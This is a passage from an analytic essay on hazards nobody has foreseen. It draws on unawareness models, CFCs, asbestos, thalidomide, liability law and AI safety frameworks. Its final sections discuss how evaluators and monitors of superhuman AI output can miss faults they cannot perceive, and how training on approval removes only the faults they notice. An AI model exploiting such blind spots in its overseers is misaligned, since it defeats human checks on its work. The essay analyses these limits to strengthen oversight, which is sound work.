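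Economists have shown that the difficulty is more than arithmetic. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, tried to add unawareness to the usual model of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Their example is a doctor fifty years earlier who had not foreseen a disease like AIDS. They distinguish this from being asked what AIDS is and being unable to say, because a doctor who hears the question knows that she does not know the answer.

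The proof uses four assumptions, each of which sounds reasonable:

- Plausibility: if someone is unaware of a possibility, she does not know that it is true, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: nobody ever knows that she is unaware of one specific possibility.
- AU introspection: if someone is unaware of a possibility, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: everyone knows whatever is true in every state.

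Suppose the doctor is unaware of AIDS. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. Plausibility then implies that she does not know that she does not know she is unaware of AIDS. But by KU introspection, it is true in every state that she does not know she is unaware of AIDS, and by necessitation she knows whatever is true in every state. She would then both know and not know the same thing, so these assumptions imply that she was never unaware of AIDS.

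In symbols, U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, K stands for knowing, ¬ for "not", Ω for all states and ∅ for none. The symbol ⊆ means that whenever the left side holds, the right side does too:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Weakening the last assumption does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if a person only has to know obvious truths about things she is aware of, then being unaware of even one thing means she is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They trace the problem to using the same states for the economist's description of the world and the person's own, which ought to be less complete. They suggest adding states as she sees them, in which a sentence about AIDS is neither true nor false.

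Their result became the standard view, but some philosophers and economists dispute how much it proves. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the mathematics but not the conclusion that these models rule out unawareness. The proof requires the assumptions to hold in every state, including states that exist in the model only to represent what someone is thinking. If the assumptions hold only in states that represent real situations, a model with just three states allows unawareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, traces the contradiction to necessitation instead and argues that revising necessitation removes it.

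Fritz and Lederman also distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory had not noticed that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understood at once when Holmes mentioned it. Similarly, a colleague can point out a question that a reviewer has failed to ask, but nobody can do so when the concept needed to ask it does not exist.

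### Revising the odds once a hazard has a name

Updating by Bayes's rule can only redistribute probability among possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for adding new ones. When a new possibility appears, a person lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion, so their odds relative to one another stay the same. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, write this as multiplying each old probability by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability given to the new possibility.

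Suppose that the reviewer with 0.9 on "harmless" and 0.1 on "poisonous" hears of a new hazard and gives it 0.2:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Poisonous | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| New hazard | not on the list | 0.2 |

"Harmless" is still nine times as likely as "poisonous". If a later experiment rules out the new hazard, Bayes's rule divides the other two probabilities by 0.8, which restores them to 0.9 and 0.1. The theory is named for this symmetry.

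Karni and Vierø apply the rule to several kinds of discovery. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans, who already knew that sex could spread disease. The discovery about yellow fever in Panama was a new link between things people already knew about. French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried the fever bred in them. The doctors gave zero probability to a connection between the water and the fever. Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero, however strong the evidence, so this case needs the new rule too. The discovery that asbestos causes lung cancer was similar, since doctors already knew about both the dust and the disease.

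The rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, but point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help a reviewer who has to decide whether to approve a gas. Chakravarty and colleagues add the assumption that different products' outcomes are independent, which determines how the new share divides among the remaining combinations of outcomes, but someone still has to supply the share itself.

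In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) and related work, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object to keeping the old odds fixed. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He suspects an affair, until someone suggests that they may be planning him a surprise party. This new explanation makes an affair less likely compared with ordinary friendship, so the odds between the two old possibilities should change. The same can happen with hazards. When Frances Kelsey learned of the nerve damage from thalidomide, she had reason to distrust the manufacturer's whole application, including its claims about ordinary poisoning. Scaling down all her old probabilities in proportion would have left her too confident in those claims.

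### Setting a share aside beforehand

A cautious reviewer would want to reserve some probability for hazards that nobody has named yet. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above" to the list of possible outcomes. It considers two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have some unforeseen long-term effect. Three outcomes for each medicine make nine combinations, five of which include at least one unforeseen effect. A person can then assign a probability to those five and feel more or less afraid of them.

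The model also allows the reserve to change as people learn. A discovery can reduce, increase or leave unchanged a person's sense of how much she is missing. Explorers who mapped a coastline left less of the Earth unknown, while discovering the structure of DNA answered one question and opened many others. The size of the reserve comes from a person's own choices, as any personal probability does in this theory, so two reviewers could reserve 1% and 30% for the same gas without breaking a rule.

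Steele and Stefánsson think people can do somewhat better than this, because experience teaches them which situations tend to produce surprises. By that reasoning, a gas that stays in the air for a century should get a larger reserve than one that breaks down in a day, and a compound unlike any in use should get a larger reserve than a small variation on an old one. This supports ranking products by how likely they seem to produce surprises, even if nobody can defend the exact numbers.

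### The argument from unconceived alternatives

The history of science is another possible guide. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued that scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they have considered. This reasoning is sound only if they have considered the serious rivals, and he thinks the record shows that they repeatedly had not. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

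Safety reviewers often reason the same way. They list the ways a product could do harm, rule each out and conclude that the product is safe. If specialists as able as Darwin failed to list the explanation that later scientists accepted, it would be odd to assume that a committee working to a deadline has listed every hazard.

Michael Devitt argues, against Stanford, that scientific methods have improved, so earlier failures do not show that today's scientists are equally likely to miss alternatives. Regulators can also now screen for ozone depletion and birth defects, which no one did in 1930. Stanford has replied that science may have become worse at exploring unusual ideas, because funding and peer review favour safe projects. Rowland's experience gives this some support, since he was allowed to study CFCs only by using money from his existing grant.

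Anjan Chakravartty makes a different objection, that parts of an old theory often survive in its successor, and people can trust those parts without having thought of every rival theory. Chemists found in 1930 that CFC-12 was hardly poisonous, and that finding remained correct after the discovery of ozone loss. This argument helps in judging whether a particular test result will last, but a reviewer who signs off a product as safe needs to know whether the list of tests was complete, and the argument does not help with that.

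Stanford's argument is therefore a good reason to keep the reserve above zero, but it does not give a rate. He chose cases in which scientists had missed something, and no one has a matching count of cases in which they had missed nothing. The argument also applies more to missing concepts than to unapplied ones, because a reviewer can reduce the number of unapplied concepts by asking specialists in other fields.

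### Toby Ord's one in thirty

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. By this he meant human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He gave one in thirty to unforeseen risks of human origin, compared with about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in ten for AI that does not share human aims. These estimates do not cover lesser harms.

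Ord argues that unforeseen risks are real by imagining that someone had asked the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks in his book.

The thought experiment supports the view that such lists are incomplete, but Ord's figure of one in thirty is a personal judgement, not a result derived from it. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range here of about one in ten to one in ninety. In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, he discussed how the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had changed, but gave no new figure for unforeseen risks.

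His figure also does not cover harms like those of asbestos or thalidomide, which killed or injured great numbers of people without threatening the species. Smaller disasters are far more common than existential ones, so anyone who accepts even one in ninety should expect an unlisted harm on the scale of asbestos to be considerably more likely.

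## Which safeguards work when the hazard is unknown?

A reviewer who reserves some probability for an unlisted hazard cannot test for the harm or set a limit on it. But she can judge a product by its general behaviour, release it slowly, ask people to look for problems, wait for better evidence of safety, or make the seller pay if something goes wrong. Governments have tried all of these, and the rules for AI borrow from several.

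### Screening by persistence

In 2013 the environmental scientist Linn Persson and her colleagues set out three conditions that an undiscovered chemical threat to the whole planet would have to meet. The chemical disrupts a process that the Earth depends on, nobody discovers the disruption until it is global or bound to become so, and the damage is hard to reverse. They expected many separate threats of this kind, according to *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*.

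Nobody can check the first condition without knowing the harm. The other two depend largely on how long a chemical lasts and how far it spreads, which chemists can often estimate. In 2019 Ian Cousins and colleagues argued that high persistence alone is reason enough for concern. If people keep releasing a chemical that hardly breaks down, the amount in the environment keeps rising and may reach a level that does some harm, known or unknown. By the time anyone notices the harm, the amount will take decades to fall.

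CFC-12 would have failed such a screen fairly early. Chemists in 1930 did not yet know all the ways the atmosphere cleans itself, but they had chosen the gas because it was so inert. A sensible regulator might still have allowed it in sealed refrigerators, where it replaced gases that poisoned people, but refused it in spray cans. Little would have been lost, since a hand pump can also spray deodorant.

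Leaded petrol and asbestos would have failed a screen for persistence too. Lead is an element, so it never breaks down, and asbestos fibres can stay in the lungs for decades. Thalidomide would have passed, because it breaks down in the body within hours. The screen also catches many harmless things, such as glass, so reviewers need to ask whether the product will spread where people cannot recover it.

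A replacement can be safer than the original and still do harm. Many manufacturers switched from CFC-12 to HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and lasts about 14 years in the air instead of about 100. If both gases were released at the same rate, the formula given earlier for CFCs puts the final amount of HFC-134a at about one-seventh that of CFC-12. But a tonne of HFC-134a traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. This hazard was already known, because the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs warm the climate. Governments accepted HFC-134a because CFC-12 was worse for both the ozone layer and the climate, and in 2016 they agreed to cut back all HFCs.

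A newer refrigerant, HFO-1234yf, lasts only days, but it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which is very persistent. The refrigerant would therefore have passed a persistence screen applied only to the gas.

Screening also lags behind the introduction of new chemicals. *One planet* repeats a 2022 finding by Persson and others that production and releases are growing faster than societies can assess or monitor them. They therefore concluded that humanity had passed a safe limit for "novel entities", meaning new substances and modified forms of life. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary"*, objects that they measured the capacity of regulators rather than a limit of the planet, though he thinks people have probably crossed one.

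*Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* describes quantifying a single limit for all such substances as "insurmountable" because critical data are missing for a large proportion of them. It concentrates on PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorine compounds. This is easier only because people already suspect that family.

### Releasing a product in stages

A seller can also supply a product to a small group, count everything that goes wrong, and widen the release only if the group does as well as similar people without the product. Nobody needs to know what to look for, as long as the count includes all illnesses and deaths.

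The size of the group sets a limit on what it can reveal. If a harm strikes a fraction p of users, the chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for small p gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 3,000 users suffers a serious injury, the makers can be 95% confident that such injuries affect fewer than about one user in 1,000. This holds only for injuries that someone would notice and that appear while the makers are still watching. The four products would have needed very different trials:

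| Harm | When it becomes visible | What a first stage would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: malformed limbs | At birth | A few dozen women who took it early in pregnancy |
| Asbestos: scarred lungs | Usually after ten years or more | Workers followed for decades, including those who left |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma | About 40 years on average | Several thousand people followed for most of their lives |
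| Leaded petrol: lower IQ | Only when researchers compare groups | Hundreds of children in each group, all tested |
| CFCs: loss of ozone | After decades of emissions | A second atmosphere for comparison |

So staged release suits thalidomide very well but doesn't work for CFCs. Even with thalidomide it raises a moral problem, because some children in the first stage would have been born with malformations. It also delays wider use in general, which is serious for a drug that saves lives.

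After thalidomide, governments began collecting reports of side effects from drugs already in use. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, under which doctors report a suspected reaction without having to prove that the drug caused it. The World Health Organization began pooling reports from several countries in 1968. Pooling makes it possible to recognise a rare defect that turns up in three cities as one pattern, whereas McBride in Sydney and Lenz in Hamburg had to identify thalidomide's effects separately.

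Such reports still depend on a doctor suspecting the drug, and on someone acting. The antibiotic Declomycin, a tetracycline, went on sale in 1959 and turned some children's teeth grey. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) lists what scientists had published about tetracyclines. A 1956 article reported that tetracycline collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described dark stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses.

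In November 1962 the manufacturer, Lederle, proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines. The FDA agreed for all except Declomycin, because there was "practically no specific clinical evidence" against it. Eight doctors then complained to Lederle about stained teeth, and the Declomycin warning appeared in December 1963. The staining was easy to see, and the FDA had already accepted the harm for closely related drugs, but waiting for separate evidence on each product still delayed the warning by most of a year.

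### Looking for hazards in advance

Some scientists search for hazards before there is a product to monitor. Since 2009 the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues have produced a yearly horizon scan, a short list of little-noticed developments that might affect nature. Specialists from different fields propose topics and vote on which to keep. The first list included microplastics and lab-grown meat, which both later attracted wide attention. Other entries developed much less.

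Looking back at a list in this way shows how many of its entries materialised, but not how many of the decade's surprises it missed. The second number matters more to someone worried about unlisted hazards, and to find it researchers would have to compile the surprises independently and check them against the list.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of them. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few laboratories hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

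Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror-image bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and it could feed on nutrients that have no left or right form. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They thought that building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror-image life.

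The hazard of mirror bacteria was what this report calls an unapplied concept. Immunologists knew how immune systems recognise microbes and chemists knew about mirror forms, but the danger became clear only when people from several fields worked it out together. It helped that no company was selling mirror bacteria. William Mansfield Clark's warning about leaded petrol also came before the product went on sale, but General Motors had already invested in it.

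Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so nobody can be sure that the warning is right. The safest course is to leave it untested by never making one, which means giving up whatever research such cells would have allowed. The scientists tried to limit this loss by not opposing work on individual mirror-image molecules, since these cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs.

A search of this kind could have found the ozone hazard from about 1970, but not in 1930. Deliberate search therefore works best when the relevant concept exists but nobody has applied it or asked the right question, and does little when the concept doesn't exist yet.

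### Precaution and its false alarms

Screening and searching produce suspicions, and someone has to decide whether to act on them. The European Environment Agency argues for acting before there is proof, because the governments in its 2001 study waited and great harm resulted. Critics of precaution reply that acting on suspicion would also block useful products over imaginary dangers. The study's editors asked industry for examples of this but received none they considered suitable.

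Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for them. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the Agency, describe the results:

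| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third |
| The evidence is still unsettled | About a third |
| No regulator acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or the action created a different risk | Most of the rest |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They count four false alarms in 88 cases, but that is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the unsettled cases could still turn out to be harmless. Of the settled cases, about 29 were real risks and four were false alarms, so about one in eight was false. If all of the roughly 29 unsettled cases proved harmless, 33 of the 62 would be false, or slightly more than half. Both figures are rough, since they assume that a government had acted in all 62 cases, but the range is too wide to show whether the fear is misplaced.

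Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to how the researchers decided that a risk was real. He argues that they sometimes accepted a disputed statistical link as causal, or treated a regulator's deliberately cautious estimate as the true value. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

The definition also leaves out some damage. A small study in 1998 suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism in 12 children. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children, but the case does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine.

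Nuclear power is another disputed entry. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and critics say this excess of caution left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that the critics ignored radioactive waste and cost, and that orders had collapsed before the accident. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. This is a good argument that fear was not the main cause of the halt in orders, but it does not show that the country was better off without the reactors.

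Some false alarms may also go undetected, because scientists have less reason to study a product once a government bans it. A harmless product may then stay under suspicion indefinitely, whereas a harmful one that stays on sale eventually produces victims.

The four accepted false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and a vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Each concerned a danger that people could name. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about regulators holding back a product without knowing what it might do. False alarms may well be more common in such cases, because scientists can test for a named danger.

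Swine flu also shows that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion and 70,000 lives. Counting money alone, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented losses that large, the spending made sense if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 2%.

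The epidemic never came, and some of the 40 million people vaccinated suffered or died as a result. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee did not discuss this openly. The director of the federal Center for Disease Control and a few committee members reportedly dismissed it during a break, saying distribution would take too long.

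A precaution can also be less drastic than a ban. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent a deadly form of food poisoning, can form chemicals that cause cancer. The US Department of Agriculture still allowed nitrites, but in 1978 it required bacon producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these chemicals.

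Such conditions would have suited CFCs, since keeping them out of spray cans would not have meant giving up safer refrigerators. For leaded petrol and thalidomide, a demand for evidence of safety would have been enough. Frances Kelsey made that demand for thalidomide at the FDA, but in 1925 critics of leaded petrol failed to persuade the Surgeon General to do the same.

### Making companies pay for harms they could not foresee

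The law can also act after the harm. An injured person suing for negligence has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Under strict liability, she has to show only that the product was defective and injured her. But many legal systems still let the company argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. American lawyers call this the "state of the art" defence, and European lawyers the "development risk" defence. A company using this defence is claiming that no concept of the hazard existed, and it benefits if the court agrees.

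In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), asbestos workers and their families asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to disallow the defence that science could not have discovered a danger at the time. The court decided that a company that had failed to warn of a danger could not use this defence. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983) summarises the court's reasons. Strict liability does not depend on blame, so a court should treat the company as having known of the danger, whatever scientists knew at the time. Companies can spread the cost of injuries across all their customers. The ruling also spares juries a confusing argument about what science could have discovered.

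The court noted a serious dispute over what the companies knew about the danger of asbestos and when, and it did not find that the danger had been undiscoverable. It cited a Texas judge who thought the industry could have known by the mid-1930s, and the history of asbestos supports an even earlier date for lung scarring. The companies might therefore well have failed to prove the defence that the court removed.

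Two years later the same court ruled on the drug Declomycin. Carol Ann Feldman had sued its maker, Lederle, because her teeth had turned grey in childhood. The New Jersey Supreme Court said that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and it limited the asbestos ruling to the circumstances of that case. In other failure-to-warn cases, a company could escape liability if it proved that it could not reasonably have known of the danger. The burden of proof fell on the company because it knew the product best. It also had to keep up with research and pay attention to complaints from doctors. The court ordered a new trial because Lederle had clearly known about the stains by the end of 1962 and had gone on selling the drug without a warning.

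The asbestos ruling remained in force for asbestos cases. In *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court relied on it again to hold companies responsible for failing to warn about asbestos replacement parts, including parts made by other firms.

These rulings create different incentives. Under the rule for Declomycin, a company has a reason to look for harms that a diligent search would reveal, but no reason to guard against others. Under the rule for asbestos, it has to pay for both kinds. It still cannot warn of a harm it has not imagined, but it can test for longer, sell less until it knows more, and buy insurance. An insurer would then have a financial reason to estimate how likely the product is to cause unforeseen harm, which is the reserve that decision theorists leave unspecified.

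The main weakness of strict liability is that a company may not be able to pay. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, seven weeks after the ruling. A company that expects a moderately large disaster to ruin it has little more to fear from a very large one.

The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products, partly to cover AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to change their laws. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), updated in August 2026, still gave that deadline.

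The directive keeps the development risk defence, but a company that uses it has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge either when it released the product or while the product was under its control. This matters for software because a manufacturer that can still supply updates counts as having control. Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2027 and keeps updating it, and in 2029 researchers describe a new way in which such systems injure people. The company probably could not defend itself over injuries in 2030 by showing that the danger was unknown in 2027. The makers of CFCs would have had no such continuing duty, because they could not recall the gas once it was in the air.

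Member states can drop the defence, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from June, shows that they are dividing over it:

| Country | Undiscoverable-defect defence |
|---|---|
| Hungary (law adopted) | Kept, but limited for medicines |
| Germany (draft) | Kept, except for products of genetic engineering |
| Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden, Czech Republic (drafts) | Kept |
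| Finland (draft) | Not allowed |

Thirteen of the 27 countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant public progress by then.

The directive also limits which harms people can claim for. Victims normally lose the right to claim ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. Most people who developed mesothelioma would be too late. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data, but not damage to the ozone layer. A child who had lost three IQ points to lead might have a claim, but could not show that she was one of those affected. A court can presume that the product caused the injury when proof is excessively difficult, but the claimant still has to show that the link is likely. Liability works best for harms like those of thalidomide, with identifiable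 victims, an obvious injury and one seller.

### How AI rules treat unlisted risks

Most rules for advanced AI begin with a list of dangers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out how the company would test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act on their own. In a clause on "unknown unknowns", OpenAI also promised to keep looking for kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. It gave little detail about how staff would do this or what would count as finding one.

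OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework emphasised dangers that the company can already describe. To put a danger on the main list, OpenAI must, among other things, be able to identify how the AI could cause severe harm and measure the ability that makes this possible. A second list holds areas that need more research before they can meet the tests. The revision also removed persuasion from the main list, although OpenAI said it would deal with it through other policies. These are reasonable ways to direct limited staff, but a hazard that nobody has thought of could not pass the tests, because nobody could identify how it would cause harm.

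The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the developers of the most capable models. It too names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But it also requires companies to follow a set process for identifying others, and to do open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a particular fault.

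Companies that sign also agree to monitor models after release and report serious incidents to the authorities. Like the reporting of drug side effects, this can reveal a harm that nobody had listed, but only if someone recognises an event as an incident and suspects the AI system. An AI system that slightly worsened the judgement of millions of people would produce no incidents to report, just as doctors could not have picked out individual patients harmed by leaded petrol.

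## Could superhuman AI output carry harms its evaluators cannot name?

The argument that superhuman AI output could carry such harms starts from the claim that AI systems will design things no person can fully check. An evaluator who cannot tell a harmful design from a harmless one has to give both the same verdict, so training on her approval will remove only the faults she notices. New designs may also arrive faster than scientists can find out what is wrong with them. Some of these claims have much better support than others, and the best-known example is weaker evidence than it seems.

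### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a fusion generator that he can build cheaply in his garage. The design works as promised, and he shares the plans online. The world gets cheap, clean power, but before long anyone can also build a thermonuclear weapon at home. Wentworth never thought to ask whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have told him that it was easy, but his request did not call for that information.

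In this scenario, the user didn't ask about a bomb, though everybody has the concept and any physicist who reviewed the plans would probably have thought of it. The scenario shows how a user can miss a familiar danger, but it doesn't show that a design could carry a harm its evaluators cannot name.

Wentworth's main concern is who has to think to ask about a danger. He compares AI with a table saw, whose danger is so obvious that users can mostly protect themselves. People want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where the dangers are much less obvious. He would rather have designers build in the protection, like a saw that stops when it touches skin, because designers have to get it right only once, whereas users have to get it right every time. If each user independently has a 99% chance of asking the right question, the chance that 1,000 users all ask it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰,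 or about 1 in 23,000. The drawback is that a designer's oversight affects every user, as Midgley's did with CFCs.

He also points out that nobody can take back published plans. Restricting an AI system to reversible actions would therefore not help unless the system also stopped giving out information.

One reader objected that the scenario is about misuse. Somebody has to decide to build the bomb, so the remedies are to control who can use the model and what it will help with. That seems right, and it makes the generator different from CFCs, which did damage nobody intended. Another reader doubted that a design is the main obstacle. A truck driver built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources as a hobby, yet people aren't setting off home-made atomic bombs, because the materials are hard to get.

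Two years later Wentworth used leaded petrol as an example. It avoids the misuse objection, since motorists harmed children without meaning to. But it is a poor example of ignorance, because William Mansfield Clark had named the danger of lead dust before the petrol went on sale. Only the loss of IQ across a population comes close to a harm that nobody could name, and the 1926 committee vaguely suspected even that.

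### How strong is the claim?

"Harms its evaluators cannot name" can mean several things, and each would need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People could name the harm, but nobody has | The generator that doubles as a bomb | An output passes review, and a specialist then shows the harm using only what people knew at the time |
| People could grasp the harm only after long study | Ozone loss from CFCs, as of 1930 | An output does damage, and explaining it takes a new measurement or theory |
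| No human could ever grasp the harm | None that anyone could describe | Damage that stays unexplained despite long, well-equipped study, though this would not be proof |

The weakest claim is almost certainly true, and the quantity of AI output alone may be enough to make it true. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The drop in comments is only a rough sign of neglect, because cleaner code also gets fewer comments.

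One proposed remedy is an audit of understanding. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, and the people responsible for it must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, work on it stops until they can. This should catch many dangers that nobody had time to think about. It would not have caught CFC-12, because any refrigerant chemist of 1930 could have explained the molecule.

The history of CFCs and mesothelioma suggests that a harm can take long study to understand. For AI, such harms are so far only a forecast. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the prospect of mathematics that people can verify but hardly comprehend, and of technologies whose design principles they struggle to conceptualise. The technologies are the greater worry, because a material that nobody understands could be widely used in buildings, while an equally obscure proof may do no harm in a journal.

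People can notice an injury without understanding how it happens. Doctors realised that thalidomide was deforming babies about fifty years before anyone knew how. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who warned that AI systems might do their worst damage in ways "beyond human comprehension", so that nobody would ever notice it. That conclusion does not follow, because the damage itself would also have to escape notice, and researchers eventually managed to measure even a loss of a few IQ points.

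Evaluators might be unable to recognise one kind of harm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes "alien harms", which humans can neither undergo nor imagine undergoing. The victim is an artificial mind, which its makers might injure without realising it. Harms to people are easier to detect, because people can report that they feel worse and others can notice when they die.

A harm that no human could grasp may also be less dangerous in practice than one that people could grasp only after long study. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that knowing we cannot understand an advanced AI system may itself be useful. An evaluator who cannot follow a design has a reason to refuse it or limit it to a small scale, whereas the chemists of 1930 had no such warning about CFC-12.

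### Why an evaluator must treat look-alikes alike

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a short proof of a limit that applies to any evaluator. Call the thing she examines s, and what she perceives of it P(s). If she cannot tell s from another thing, s′, then P(s) = P(s′). Mahran assumes that everything she does depends on s only through what she perceives. Her verdict is then f(s) = g(P(s)), where g is whatever rule she uses to turn perceptions into verdicts. If P(s) = P(s′), it follows that:

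f(s) = g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) = f(s′)

An evaluator who has no concept of a hazard gives the same verdict to two outputs that differ only in that hazard. If Midgley had brought the testers of 1930 both CFC-12 and an imaginary twin that breaks down harmlessly near the ground within two weeks, they would have given both gases the same verdict.

| | CFC-12 | Imaginary twin |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | No | No |
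| Injures guinea pigs at 20% of the air for two hours | No | No |
| Irritates eyes or lungs | No | No |
| Costs too much | No | No |
| Lasts for decades in the open air (not tested) | Yes | No |

Both gases gave the same results in the first four rows, so the testers had to pass both or reject both, however wisely they weighed them. Thinking harder would have changed their rule, g, but not the information they had, P. Testing on 1,200 guinea pigs instead of twelve would not have helped either, because both gases would still have given the same result. Four yes-or-no tests have at most 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of results, so they sort all gases into at most 16 groups, and every gas in a group must get the same verdict.

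The solution is to add a test that distinguishes gases the other tests treat as the same. Mahran proves the equivalent for monitors of AI systems. An extra monitor improves the group's ability to distinguish cases only if it can tell apart two things that no existing monitor can. In 1930, a second toxicology laboratory would have added nothing, but a chemist who measured how long the gases lasted would have told the two apart. Several mediocre evaluators with different blind spots can therefore do better together than one excellent evaluator. It is hard to know when more evaluators are needed, because a pass from one that misses the relevant distinctions looks the same as a pass from one that can make them.

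The proof is sound, but it does not show how many harmful outputs resemble harmless ones. Mahran also acknowledges that being able to tell two outputs apart is not enough to judge them. For example, by 1973 Lovelock could measure CFC-11 over the open ocean and knew that it persisted, but he lacked the concept he needed to recognise the danger.

The proof still allows an evaluator to keep out the harmful gas by rejecting both, much as Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide. But people would then have to do without the harmless one.

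### Why the remaining faults may be the hidden ones

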